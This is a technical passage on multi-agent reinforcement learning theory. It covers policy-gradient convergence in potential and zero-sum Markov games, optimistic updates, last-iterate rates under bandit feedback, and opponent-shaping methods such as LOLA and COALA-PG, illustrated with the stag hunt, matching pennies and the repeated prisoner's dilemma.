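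Plank and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, trace α to a visible feature of the game. Each of N players steers its own state, sees only that state, and pays a quadratic cost that depends on everyone's states. In one version, player i pays a weight ωᵢⱼ times the squared distance between its state and player j's, as members of a flock might. The bound on α is proportional to

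C = maxᵢ Σⱼ |ωᵢⱼ − ωⱼᵢ|

so only asymmetry matters, however strong the interactions are. If player 1 puts a weight of 1 on its distance to player 2, and player 2 puts 0.8 on the same distance, the pair contributes 0.2.

When C = 0, the potential is exact, and Plank and Zhang prove that independent policy gradient converges to an equilibrium from any reasonable start. Each update shrinks a bound on the error by a constant factor, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes about the same number of updates. When C is positive, the players converge equally fast to an approximate equilibrium whose error is proportional to C.

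This is a much better outcome than the cycles that Mazumdar and colleagues found in linear-quadratic games. However, each player here has its own state instead of sharing one as those controllers did, and the proof assumes that the potential's only local optimum is the global one.

### Converging to the worse equilibrium

A guarantee that the agents converge to an equilibrium isn't enough to predict which one they reach. The table shows how both hunters' probabilities change from a starting value of 1/2, using exact gradients and a step size of 0.4.

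| Updates | Probability of Stag | Each hunter's expected payoff | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 2.44 | −1.63 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 2.55 | −1.07 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 2.79 | −0.45 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2.97 | −0.06 |

The hunters approach the equilibrium in which both hunt hare and earn 3 each, although each would earn 4 if both hunted stag. Φ rises throughout, while both payoffs fall at first. Hunters that start with the same probability of hunting stag learn to hunt stag only if that probability is above 3/4, the mixed equilibrium. If one starts at 1/2 and both take small steps, the other must start above about 0.885 for them to end up hunting stag.

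Finding the global maximum of Φ would not help, because the worse equilibrium has the higher potential. Φ is 0 when both hunt hare and −2 when both hunt stag. Differences in Φ measure how a hunter's payoff changes when only that hunter switches. A hunter loses 3 by switching to stag while the other hunts hare, but only 1 by switching to hare while the other hunts stag.

Noise in the gradient estimates can change the outcome. When the hunters use REINFORCE with no baseline and one round per update, two successful stag hunts in a row raise each hunter's probability of hunting stag from 1/2 to 0.79, which is past the boundary. This happens in about 12% of runs, though later estimates can still move the hunters back across it.

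Pooling the payoffs moves the boundary to 3/8. The hunters' total expected payoff is 6 − 3p₁ − 3p₂ + 8p₁p₂, and its slope in p₁ is positive whenever p₂ exceeds 3/8. If both hunters start at 1/2, they now learn to hunt stag. If both start below 3/8, they still learn to hunt hare, for a total of 6 instead of 8. A shared reward makes the best outcome the highest point of Φ, but learning can still end at a lower peak.

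The price of anarchy measures how much a group can lose in this way by comparing its worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. For the hunters, the worst equilibrium yields 6 of a possible 8. Leonardos and colleagues left general bounds on the price of anarchy in Markov potential games as an open question.

Agents from different teams may fail when paired with each other, even if each team has found a best equilibrium. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) use a game with three actions. Two partners earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. One training run may settle on the first action and another on the second. Partners from the same run then earn 2, but partners from different runs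 earn −2.

In this game, every run learns the same policy when the entropy coefficient is above a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2. If each agent then always takes its most likely action, they all choose the third action and earn a reward of 1 with any partner. In the card game Hanabi, a coefficient of only 0.05 made agents from different runs almost fully compatible. But in the memory game Yokai, a coefficient high enough to make all runs agree produced a very poor policy.

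### What independent choices cost

Agents that choose separately cannot coordinate their random choices. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five drones, of which exactly two must climb to relay messages. If each drone climbs with probability p, the chance of success is 10p²(1 − p)³. This chance peaks at 0.3456, when p = 0.4, while a central controller could succeed every time.

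The gap depends on all five drones using the same probability, although Gupta and colleagues attribute it to independent policies. If drones 1 and 2 always climb and the others never do, the team always succeeds, and each drone still follows its own policy. Learners with separate parameters can find such roles. At p = 0.4 every drone's gradient is zero, but the point is a saddle of the potential. *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows this for any equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. Noise will therefore tend to push the drones away from this point and towards different roles. Drones that share one set of parameters and receive identical observations cannot learn different roles.

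When every agent sees the full state and all share one reward, choosing independently does not lower the best achievable return, because some deterministic joint policy attains it. Choosing independently does lower it when the agents need to randomise together, as in the example of matching food and drink at a meal, or when each agent sees something the others don't. In the second case, a central controller could combine the observations, while separate agents would have to communicate.

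Action-graph policies provide some of this communication. Before choosing an action, each agent receives a learned summary of all the agents' observations and available actions, but the agents still make their random choices separately. Gupta and colleagues report success rates of 80–95% on coordination tasks where other methods reached 10–25%. Part of the advantage may come from the extra information, which fully independent agents lack.

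## What happens in zero-sum games

A two-player zero-sum game has a potential function only in the trivial case where neither player's policy affects what the other could gain by switching. The convergence proofs for aligned interests therefore don't apply to other zero-sum games. Plain gradient learning fails in one of the simplest of these games, even with exact gradients.

### Cycling and divergence

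In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 pays player 2 one unit if the coins match and receives one unit if they differ. Let x be player 1's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let y be the same difference for player 2. Both numbers lie between −1 and 1, and player 1's expected payment is xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where each player shows heads half the time.

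Player 1 descends on xy and player 2 ascends. If they update at the same time with step size η, then

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx

Ignore the limits on x and y for now. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the cross terms cancel. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5%, at every step. After 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as large as at the start.

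The joint gradient step is always at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so each step follows the tangent of a circle around the equilibrium and ends slightly outside it. Smaller steps only slow the growth in distance from the equilibrium. Reducing the step size over time doesn't bring the point closer either, because every step still multiplies the distance by a factor above 1. The eigenvalues of the game Jacobian are ±i, so their real parts are zero. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this game to explain why such networks are hard to train. One network produces images, the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and their training can oscillate even without noise.

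Probabilities are bounded, so in the real game a player whose step would take it past −1 or 1 stops there. From x = 0.1 and y = 0, the players reach the edge after about 470 steps. After that, their distance from the equilibrium never falls below 1, because a player stopped at the edge is already at distance 1 and every step in which neither player is stopped increases the distance. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) describes the same pattern for a larger family of games of this form.

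If the players take turns, with player 2 computing its step from player 1's new x, their distance from the equilibrium stops growing but does not shrink to zero. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays exactly constant, so with η = 0.1 the distance varies by about 5%. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that alternating updates stay bounded in all unconstrained games with such a product form, provided the step size is not too large.

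### The last iterate and the time average

The usual measure of error in a zero-sum game is the duality gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by switching policies. It is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In matching pennies the gap is |x| + |y|, so it is always at least 1 for players who circle along the edge, and its maximum is 2.

Their average policies do much better. Over a full turn, positive and negative values of x nearly cancel, and so do those of y. In games with one state this works for a general reason. Write V(x, y) for player 1's expected payment. V is linear in each player's action probabilities, so the gap of the average policies after T rounds equals

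max over y′ of (1/T) Σ V(xₜ, y′) − min over x′ of (1/T) Σ V(x′, yₜ)

Subtracting the average actual payment from the first term and adding it back to the second turns this into a sum of two regrets. A player's regret is how much better it would have done per round with the best single policy in hindsight. If both regrets shrink, the average policies approach equilibrium, even if the policies in use never do. Gidel and colleagues cite a rate of 1/√t for ordinary gradient steps on a bounded set. For alternating updates, *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a rate of 1/T when some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability.

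Without the limits on x and y, the average can move away from the equilibrium. From a start at x = 1 and y = 0, it is about 0.26 away after 100 simultaneous steps and 1.44 away after 1,000.

In Markov games, averaging policies can fail because the return is no longer linear in the policy. Suppose player 1 reaches a second state by going left in the first, and gets a reward of −1 if it then goes left again and 0 otherwise. One policy goes left and then right. Another goes right in the first state, so it never reaches the second, where it would go left. Both policies have a return of 0, but their average goes left half the time in each state and has an expected return of −1/4. Player 1 could instead draw one old policy at random before each episode and follow it throughout, but it would have to store all its old policies.

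Neural networks add a practical problem, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their policies. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2025) note in *The Harder Path* that it isn't clear how to average policies that networks represent. For both reasons, much of the recent work is on finding methods whose last iterate converges.

### Letting one player learn more slowly

Unequal step sizes can keep one player close to equilibrium. If the players start matching pennies at x = 1 and y = 0, with a step size of 0.001 for player 1 and 0.1 for player 2, player 2 quickly moves to y = 1, its best reply. Player 1 then lowers x by 0.001 per step and gets close to zero after about 1,000 steps. Because player 2 needs time to reverse, x overshoots zero and then swings between about −0.1 and 0.1. The amplitude of this swing is roughly the square root of the ratio of player 1's step size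 to player 2's.

Player 1 therefore never risks losing much more than about 0.1, even against a best response. Player 2's policy keeps swinging between −1 and 1, and an opponent who knew its current value could exploit it fully. The slow player in effect descends the worst-case loss, max over y of V(x, y), while the fast player keeps moving to the y that attains this maximum.

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that this works in two-player zero-sum Markov games with finitely many states and actions. The players learn independently, so neither sees the other's actions. Each updates its action probabilities with REINFORCE after every episode. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and each step ends the episode with probability at least ζ. For a target error ε, the orders of magnitude are as follows.

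| | Slow player | Fast player |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | ε^10.5 | ε⁶ |
| Exploration rate | ε | ε² |
| Step size at ε = 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Exploration rate at ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The exponents come from a more general theorem, which assumes gradient estimates of bounded variance and uses step sizes of order ε⁴ for the fast player and ε⁸ for the slow one. The variance of REINFORCE grows as one over the exploration rate, so the proof multiplies the fast player's step by ε² and the slow player's by ε^2.5. The fast player has to explore less because the bound depends on the square root of the error from its exploration.

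If player 1 is the slow one, the guarantee is

expected value of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over π₂ of V(π₁⁽ⁱ⁾, π₂) ] − V* ≤ ε

Here π₁⁽ⁱ⁾ is player 1's policy in episode i, N is the number of episodes, and V* is player 1's loss at equilibrium. If player 1 picks one of its N policies at random and keeps it, its loss is on average at most V* + ε, even against the best possible opponent. The bound does not apply to the last policy alone or to the fast player. A second run with the roles swapped gives player 2 a policy with the same guarantee, and the pair has an expected gap of at most 2ε.

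The number of episodes also depends on a mismatch coefficient, C. When one player's policy is fixed and the other plays a best reply, the mismatch is the largest ratio, across states, of the share of time the players spend in a state to the probability of starting there. If there are several best replies, C uses the one with the smallest mismatch. C is the largest mismatch over all fixed policies of either player.

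The mismatch coefficient for potential games covers every joint policy, while C covers only those in which at least one player replies optimally. Daskalakis and colleagues give a five-state game in which no episode starts in one of the states, and the players reach that state only if both choose the wrong action. The coefficient over all joint policies is therefore infinite, but C is finite.

With S states and at most A actions per player, the number of episodes is of order

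A^10.75 · S^1.25 · C^17.5 / (ε^12.5 · ζ^48.5)

At ε = 0.1, the factor for ε alone is about 3 trillion, and halving ε multiplies it by almost 5,800. Halving ζ, which allows episodes twice as long, multiplies the total by about 400 trillion. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents, so the result is best read as a proof that independent policy gradient can work in zero-sum Markov games, and is of little use for estimating how long training would take.

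The players must agree in advance on who learns slowly. This coordination takes only one bit of information, and they never have to exchange anything again. If both learned slowly or both learned fast, their speeds would be equal and they could cycle, as in matching pennies. A developer who trains both players in a simulator can assign the roles, but competing owners would have to talk to each other first, and only the slow player gets the guarantee. Daskalakis and colleagues reserve the term "strong independence" for methods that need no such agreement, and they left guarantees for those methods as an open question.

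The game itself doesn't require unequal roles. *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) treats both players alike. Each round computes the exact value of the current joint policy, then solves a small payoff table at every state to find both players' next policies. This procedure can cycle, so Li adds a regularisation term, similar in purpose to an entropy bonus, and shrinks it from round to round. The joint policy then comes within ε of equilibrium in on the order of log(1/ε)/(1 − γ)² rounds, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes about the same number of rounds. But the method needs the rules of the game and both players' policies, which independent learners don't have.

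### Optimistic updates

Another way to stop the cycling is for each player to step along a forecast of its next gradient. The simplest forecast assumes that the gradient will change by as much as it did last time:

forecast = current gradient + (current gradient − previous gradient)

Suppose the players in matching pennies start at x = 1 and y = 0, and an ordinary step with η = 0.1 takes them to x = 1 and y = 0.1. Player 1's gradient is y, which has risen from 0 to 0.1, so player 1 forecasts 0.2. Player 2's gradient is x, which has stayed at 1, so player 2 forecasts 1.

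| | New x | New y | Squared distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| Ordinary step | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 | 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 | 1.0201 |
| Optimistic step | 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 | 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 | 1.0004 |

Player 2 moves to 0.2, as player 1 predicted. The ordinary step increases the distance, while the optimistic step reduces it. After 1,000 optimistic steps, the distance falls from 1 to about 0.006, whereas ordinary steps would raise it to 145. Each player needs only its own current and previous gradients, and both use the same step size.

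The older extragradient method gets its forecast by having both players take a provisional step and compute their gradients there. They then apply those gradients from the original point. According to Gidel and colleagues, each update in this game multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which gives almost the same speed as optimism. But each update takes two gradients, and the players have to try out the provisional policies together.

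*Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) proves that, with exact gradients and a constant step size, the gap of the last iterate of optimistic gradient descent-ascent shrinks as 1/√T in every smooth monotone game. In a monotone game, to first order, two joint policies never move further apart when all players follow their gradients. All one-state zero-sum games are monotone.

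The method works less well with sampled gradients. If two successive estimates have independent noise of variance σ², the forecast has variance 4σ² + σ² = 5σ². Near the equilibrium, the true gradient hardly changes between updates, so the forecast mostly extrapolates noise. With a constant step size, the players keep moving around the equilibrium without converging to it.

**Optimism in Markov games.** The usual proofs also require Minty's condition, which says that the combined gradient step must not point away from one fixed point, normally the equilibrium, whatever the joint policy. Daskalakis and colleagues show that a Markov game with a single state can violate it. Here is one of their games with numbers filled in. The entries are player 1's payments at each step until play stops.

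| | Player 2: first action | Player 2: second action | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: first action** | −1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| **Player 1: second action** | −0.5 | 0 | 100% |

At the only equilibrium, both players choose their second action. If both choose their first, player 1 receives 1 per step for ten steps on average. Player 1's slope towards its first action is 95 there, because switching would end a profitable game. Player 2's slope towards the equilibrium is only 15, so the combined gradient points away from the equilibrium.

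Extragradient still converged from that starting point in a game of this kind, with a step size of 0.01. It also converged in a randomly generated game that violates the condition even near the equilibrium, though more slowly and with oscillations. Daskalakis and colleagues left a proof as an open problem.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023) solved part of this problem in *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller*. In the table above, only player 1's action affects the chance of stopping. When one player controls the transitions in this way, a weaker condition holds, which allows each player's gradient to be multiplied by a positive factor first. For this game, a suitable factor for player 1 is proportional to its current chance of stopping, which is small exactly where its slope is too large. With exact gradients, optimistic learners then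 reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in O(1/ε²) updates. The result covers all two-player zero-sum Markov games with a single controller, and some games with more players.

### What seeing the opponent's actions changes

An agent can get an unbiased gradient estimate without observing the other agents' actions. In zero-sum games, though, observing them affects how fast the last iterate can converge.

In a one-state game with an unknown payoff table, where each player sees its own action and a noisy payoff after each round, standard methods reduce the duality gap of the average policies at a rate of t^(−1/2) after t rounds. Fiegel and colleagues prove that the last iterate cannot match this rate if the players do not see each other's actions. No method can guarantee in every game that the root mean square of the last iterate's duality gap shrinks faster than t^(−1/4), or that its mean shrinks faster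 than t^(−1/3).

Their proof uses games with two actions per player. The entries here are the probabilities that player 1 loses one unit to player 2.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 2/3 − u | 1/3 + u |
| **Player 1: B** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The number u is small, and player 1 does not know its sign. Player 1's equilibrium probability of choosing A is 0.59 if u is 0.05 and 0.43 if u is −0.05. Player 2's equilibrium policy is 1/2 in both cases.

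If player 2 chooses A with probability 1/2 + δ, player 1's expected loss from A is 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δu, and its loss from B does not depend on u. Player 1's expected loss from A therefore differs by 4δ|u| between the two possible games. If player 2 has reached its equilibrium, δ is zero and player 1 can learn nothing about u, however long it plays.

A rough calculation gives the rate. To keep the gap below g, player 2 must hold δ to order g, and player 1 must distinguish games in which u is of order g. The differences between these games then change player 1's losses by order g². Detecting a difference this small takes about 1/g⁴ rounds, so after t rounds g must be at least of order t^(−1/4).

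If player 1 sees player 2's actions, it can consider just the rounds in which both chose A. Its losses in those rounds differ by 2|u| between the two games, whatever δ is, so about 1/g² rounds are enough, which gives a rate of t^(−1/2). Seeing the opponent's actions improves the exponent because this information remains useful after the opponent has almost stopped moving. Using the same information in a baseline only reduces the variance of a gradient estimate.

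The mean gap has a better limit because rare bad rounds raise it only slightly. If both players explore freely in a fraction t^(−1/3) of the rounds, those rounds add about t^(−1/3) to the mean gap and supply about t^(2/3) useful samples, enough for an accuracy of t^(−1/3) in the remaining rounds. The players have to explore in the same rounds, so Fiegel and colleagues let them share one random number at the start.

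*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that matches the t^(−1/4) limit on the convergence rate, up to logarithmic factors. The players don't need to see each other's actions or share a random number. If both players use the algorithm, the bound holds with high probability for all rounds simultaneously.

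Of the recent algorithms, this one is the closest to policy gradient. Each player divides its loss by the probability of the action it took, as REINFORCE does when the parameters are the action probabilities. One difference is a penalty on the sum of −log(probability) over all actions, which keeps every probability positive. The penalty's weight shrinks roughly as t^(−1/4) and the step size as t^(−3/4).

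The second difference is that the algorithm scales the step for an action with a small probability κ by about κ². The estimate for such an action can be of order 1/κ, so the scaling changes the action's probability by an amount of order ηκ instead of η/κ. The estimate's variance can still be arbitrarily large, but its effect on the policy stays bounded.

**Using the opponent's actions.** In May 2026, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, reached t^(−1/2). They assume a fixed payoff table with d actions per player and expected payoffs between −1 and 1. After every round, both players see both actions and the same noisy payoff. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now any chosen chance of failure, the gap at every round t is at most of the order of

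d² · √( log(d · log t / δ) / t )

The method takes no gradient steps. Play proceeds in phases, each twice as long as the one before:

1. Average the payoffs from the last phase for each pair of actions, to get an estimate of the whole payoff table.
2. Add the same kind of logarithmic penalty for each player, and solve the resulting game for both players' policies.
3. Play these policies unchanged until the phase ends.

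The players change their policies only about 20 times in a million rounds. Both have the same record, so each can calculate its new policy alone. Each also computes the other's policy in the process, so these players are far from independent learners.

Step 2 must keep exploring because the players may need to play bad pairs of actions to judge a good one. Hait and colleagues give a game with three actions in which both players' third action is nearly optimal. To learn how close it is to optimal, the players need payoffs from pairs in which one player uses its second action. Those pairs have gaps above 1, so a method that stopped playing bad pairs would never find this out. Mixing a shrinking share of uniformly random actions into the best current estimate guarantees a rate of only t^(−1/4), even when the players see each other's actions.

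Hait and colleagues compared their method with five others on two simulated security games, with tables of 61 × 21 and 39 × 35 actions. It had the smallest gap in both games over 10 million rounds, averaged over ten runs. The five included both algorithms by Fiegel and colleagues and a simpler method that also uses the opponent's actions.

The factor d² makes the bound weak in large games. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) reduces the bound to √(d/t), up to logarithmic factors, which no method can improve in general. With ten actions per player, this cuts the number of rounds needed by a factor of about 1,000. Each player updates a hidden policy by multiplying its probabilities by exponential weights, but plays a running average of the hidden policies. Both players see the same data here too, and each computes both players' policies.

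These results give no rate for REINFORCE with a baseline that uses the opponent's action. The faster methods either estimate payoffs for pairs of actions or reweight samples to account for the opponent's choice. They gain their speed by combining one of these steps with control over how both policies change.

### Markov games without the opponent's actions

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) extended the t^(−1/4) rate to Markov games. The players learn along one unbroken trajectory and see only states, their own actions and their own payoffs. With high probability, the bound holds for the policies in use at every round, and for every starting state. The previous bound under the same conditions shrank slightly more slowly than t^(−1/9).

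| Result | Game | Opponent's actions | Gap after t rounds | Extra rounds to cut the bound tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiegel and colleagues (2025) | One state | Unseen | At best t^(−1/4) | × 10,000 |
| Fiegel and colleagues (2026) | One state | Unseen | t^(−1/4) | × 10,000 |
| Hait and colleagues | One state | Seen | d² · t^(−1/2) | × 100 |
| Zhang (September 2026) | One state | Seen | d^(1/2) · t^(−1/2) | × 100 |
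| Zhang (October 2026) | Markov | Unseen | t^(−1/4) | × 10,000 |

The rates in the table leave out logarithmic factors. The first row gives a bound on the root mean square of the gap, and the other rows give bounds that hold with high probability.

The Markov result assumes that, under every pair of policies, the players can get from any state to any other in at most L steps on average. This excludes games with dead ends, and games in which a player can keep away from some state for good. For players with A and B actions, the gap is at most of the order of

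(A + B) · (L + 1)^(1/4) / [ (1 − γ)^(9/4) · (t + 1)^(1/4) ]

Suppose each player has two actions, L is 10 and γ is 0.95. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap is at most 20. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ rounds to reduce the gap to 1.

The algorithm has more parts than policy gradient. In each state, the player treats its decision as a one-state game whose payoffs combine the immediate reward with an estimate of later rewards. It uses a logarithmic penalty to learn a policy for this local game, much as the 2026 algorithm by Fiegel and colleagues does. But the local games change whenever the value estimates change, so policy learning and value learning can interfere with each other.

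In Zhang's solution, each player updates three quantities at different speeds. A moving average of observed rewards and next-state values changes fastest, the policy changes more slowly, and the values that define the local games change slowest. These values change only after the players have visited every state at least once since the last change, and then only by a limited amount. If the moving average still differs greatly from these values, the penalty also shrinks more slowly.

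Each player makes both fast and slow updates, so neither has to learn more slowly than the other. But both must run the same algorithm from the same initial estimates and know how many actions the other has. They must also know that the game is zero-sum, which lets each work out the other's payoff from its own. If the opponent does something else but its policy eventually settles, the policy of the player running the algorithm approaches a best reply to it.

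## Accounting for how other agents will learn in response

Suppose two players in a stag hunt start out equally likely to choose stag or hare. If each follows the gradient of their own expected reward, both end up choosing hare. Neither gradient includes the effect of a change in one player's policy on what the other learns.

Suppose that after a round, hunter 2 takes one gradient step, Δθ₂ = η₂ · ∂J₂/∂θ₂. Hunter 1 could follow either of two derivatives.

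| Own gradient | Gradient that includes hunter 2's learning |
|---|---|
| ∂J₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁ | d/dθ₁ J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ₁)) |

By the chain rule, the second equals

∂J₁/∂θ₁ + (∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁) · ∂J₁/∂θ₂

with both derivatives of J₁ taken after hunter 2's step. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) separates two effects here. Hunter 1 anticipates hunter 2's step by computing its own gradient at the policy hunter 2 is about to have, and it shapes the step by changing what hunter 2 will find worth doing.

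At the starting policies with η₂ = 0.4, hunter 2's step lowers its probability of Stag to 0.475. Anticipation alone therefore changes hunter 1's gradient from −0.25 to −0.275. Shaping adds 0.05, because a higher θ₁ makes Stag more attractive to hunter 2, and hunter 1 gains when hunter 2 hunts stag. The total, −0.225, is still negative, so one small update by hunter 2 is not enough to reverse the direction of hunter 1's step.

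### A repeated prisoner's dilemma against a learner

The omission matters more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other earns 2.

Let player 2 cooperate with probability q in every round. Player 1 cooperates with probability r if player 2 cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Over a long game, their average payoffs per round are

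J₁ = q(2 − r) and J₂ = q(2r − 1)

Player 1's own gradient with respect to r is −q. If q is fixed, returning favours only lowers player 1's reward, so player 1 learns to stop. But player 2's gradient with respect to q is 2r − 1. When r falls below 1/2, player 2 learns to defect, and both players end up with nothing.

Now let player 2 take a step of η₂ = 0.1 on q after each game, and let player 1 add up its payoffs over M games. At q = r = 1/2, the derivative of that total with respect to r is

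−0.5M + 0.15M(M − 1)

The first term is the sum of player 1's own gradients, and the second is the effect through player 2's learning. The derivative is −0.5 for one game, +0.5 for five and +8.5 for ten, so a player that looks five or more games ahead should return favours more often.

It should not return all of them, though. With r = 1, which is tit-for-tat, each player would earn 1 per round. With r = 0.6, player 2 still learns to cooperate every time, but player 1 earns 1.4 per round and player 2 earns 0.2. This is extortion, a type of strategy that Press and Dyson described in 2012.

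### LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed the first widely used method for shaping another learner. Their method, LOLA, assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, meaning one that follows its own gradient, and differentiates through its next step. Agent 1 moves along

∂J₁/∂θ₁ + η₂ · (∂²J₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) · ∂J₁/∂θ₂

This version keeps the shaping term and drops the anticipation, so it gives −0.20 in the hunters' game.

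Agent 1 can estimate the second derivative from play by multiplying agent 2's return by both agents' scores. At the hunters' starting policies, the four equally likely outcomes give 1, −0.75, 0 and 0.75, which average to the correct 0.25. The full shaping term, however, is the product of two estimates, and computing both from the same rounds biases it. With one round and η₂ = 1, the product averages 0.219 instead of 0.125. The bias is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, so it hardly matters in the batches of 4,000 rounds Foerster and colleagues used.

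To account for how agent 2 will learn, agent 1 needs information that is harder to get. It needs agent 2's parameters to compute agent 2's scores, and it also needs agent 2's rewards, learning rule and step size. A model fitted to agent 2's actions can replace the parameters but not the other information.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. With exact derivatives, the average rewards were as follows.

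| Learner | Its reward against a naive learner | Its reward against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent gets a higher reward by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever learner its opponent uses. A more elaborate learner that assumed its opponent was using LOLA gained nothing from that assumption, receiving −1.17 against LOLA. With sampled gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.17 over 50 runs, and pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98.

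In the Coin Game, an agent scores one point for any coin it picks up, but the other agent loses two points if the coin is the other agent's colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time. LOLA agents that used fitted models of each other instead did so about 60% of the time, and naive learners did so about half the time.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three weaknesses of LOLA: it assumes a known learning rule, its higher derivatives are noisy, and it counts only the immediate effect on the other agent's update. The example above shows the third weakness. With η₂ = 0.1, a player that looks one update ahead gets a derivative of −0.2 at q = r = 1/2, so it learns to return fewer favours.

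Advantage Alignment is a later method that avoids differentiating through an update. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), each agent adds to its advantage a term that multiplies the other agents' current advantages by a discounted sum of its own past advantages. An agent therefore favours actions that help the others if it has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt them if it has done worse. The term can be added to PPO, but it requires estimates of the other agents' advantages.

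### COALA-PG: many episodes as one trajectory

The score-function estimate already accounts for any reaction within an episode. If the episode is long enough to contain the other agents' updates, the estimate also accounts for their learning. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues built COALA-PG on this idea in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024).

Some methods join M ordinary episodes into one long trajectory, during which agent 1 keeps its parameters θ₁ fixed and the other agents update theirs after each episode. The others' parameters are then a hidden part of the state, and their learning rules are part of how the state changes. In the probability of the long trajectory, θ₁ appears only in agent 1's own action probabilities, π₁(a | h), where h is everything agent 1 has observed so far, including in earlier episodes. The derivative of the log-probability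 with respect to θ₁ is therefore again the sum of agent 1's scores, which agent 1 can compute without second derivatives or the other agents' parameters or rewards.

The procedure is:

1. Start the other agents from their initial policies.
2. Play B episodes in parallel, because practical learners average their updates over a batch.
3. Let each of the other agents update from its B episodes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until M episodes have passed in each of the B lines of play.
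5. Compute agent 1's gradient estimate and update θ₁.
6. Return to step 1.

The batches complicate the credit for each action. One action changes only about 1/B of the learner's update, but that update then affects all B lines. For the action at step l of line b, with score z_lb, let C_lb be agent 1's remaining reward in the current episode of that line. Let F_lb′ be its reward in all later episodes of line b′. The estimate is

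ĝ₁ = Σ_b Σ_l z_lb · (1/B) · [ C_lb + Σ_b′ F_lb′ ]

It credits each action with the later rewards of all the lines, but excludes the other lines' rewards in the current episode because the action cannot affect them before the learner updates.

M-FOS, an earlier method for shaping learners over many episodes, omits the factor 1/B in front of C_lb. Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed this rule from the published M-FOS code. In the ten-game prisoner's dilemma above, the own gradients add up to −5 and the effect through learning is +13.5. With 16 parallel games, M-FOS would compute 16 × (−5) + 13.5 = −66.5, so player 1 would learn to return fewer favours even though the true gradient is +8.5. Applying REINFORCE to each line separately keeps only about a sixteenth of the learning effect, giving −5 + 13.5/16 ≈ −4.2, which also has the wrong sign.

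### When the estimate is unbiased

Meulemans and colleagues prove that the formula averages to the exact gradient of agent 1's expected reward over the long trajectory. They treat the other agents as part of a fixed environment, so those agents' learning rules and the distribution of their starting policies must stay the same from one trajectory to the next. If two agents both use COALA-PG, each updates its parameters only between trajectories. Each ignores the other's updates, just as an ordinary learner ignores updates that other agents make during a trajectory.

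The sum must also include every line that the same learner trains on. Agent 1 doesn't strictly need information about when the learner updates. It could credit each action with all later rewards in all B lines, but this would add noise. In the experiments, the training program had information about which opponents were naive and used a simpler formula against the others. The full formula would have been unbiased against both kinds, but noisier.

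The objective covers only M episodes, so later benefits don't count. The theorem describes the basic estimate, but the prisoner's dilemma experiments fed that estimate into PPO with clipping and four passes over each batch. Those training updates were biased, although the settings avoided bias from the critic.

### Why extortion can turn into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues used exact gradients in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that learning-aware agents learn to extort naive learners. When two agents that had learned to extort then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate.

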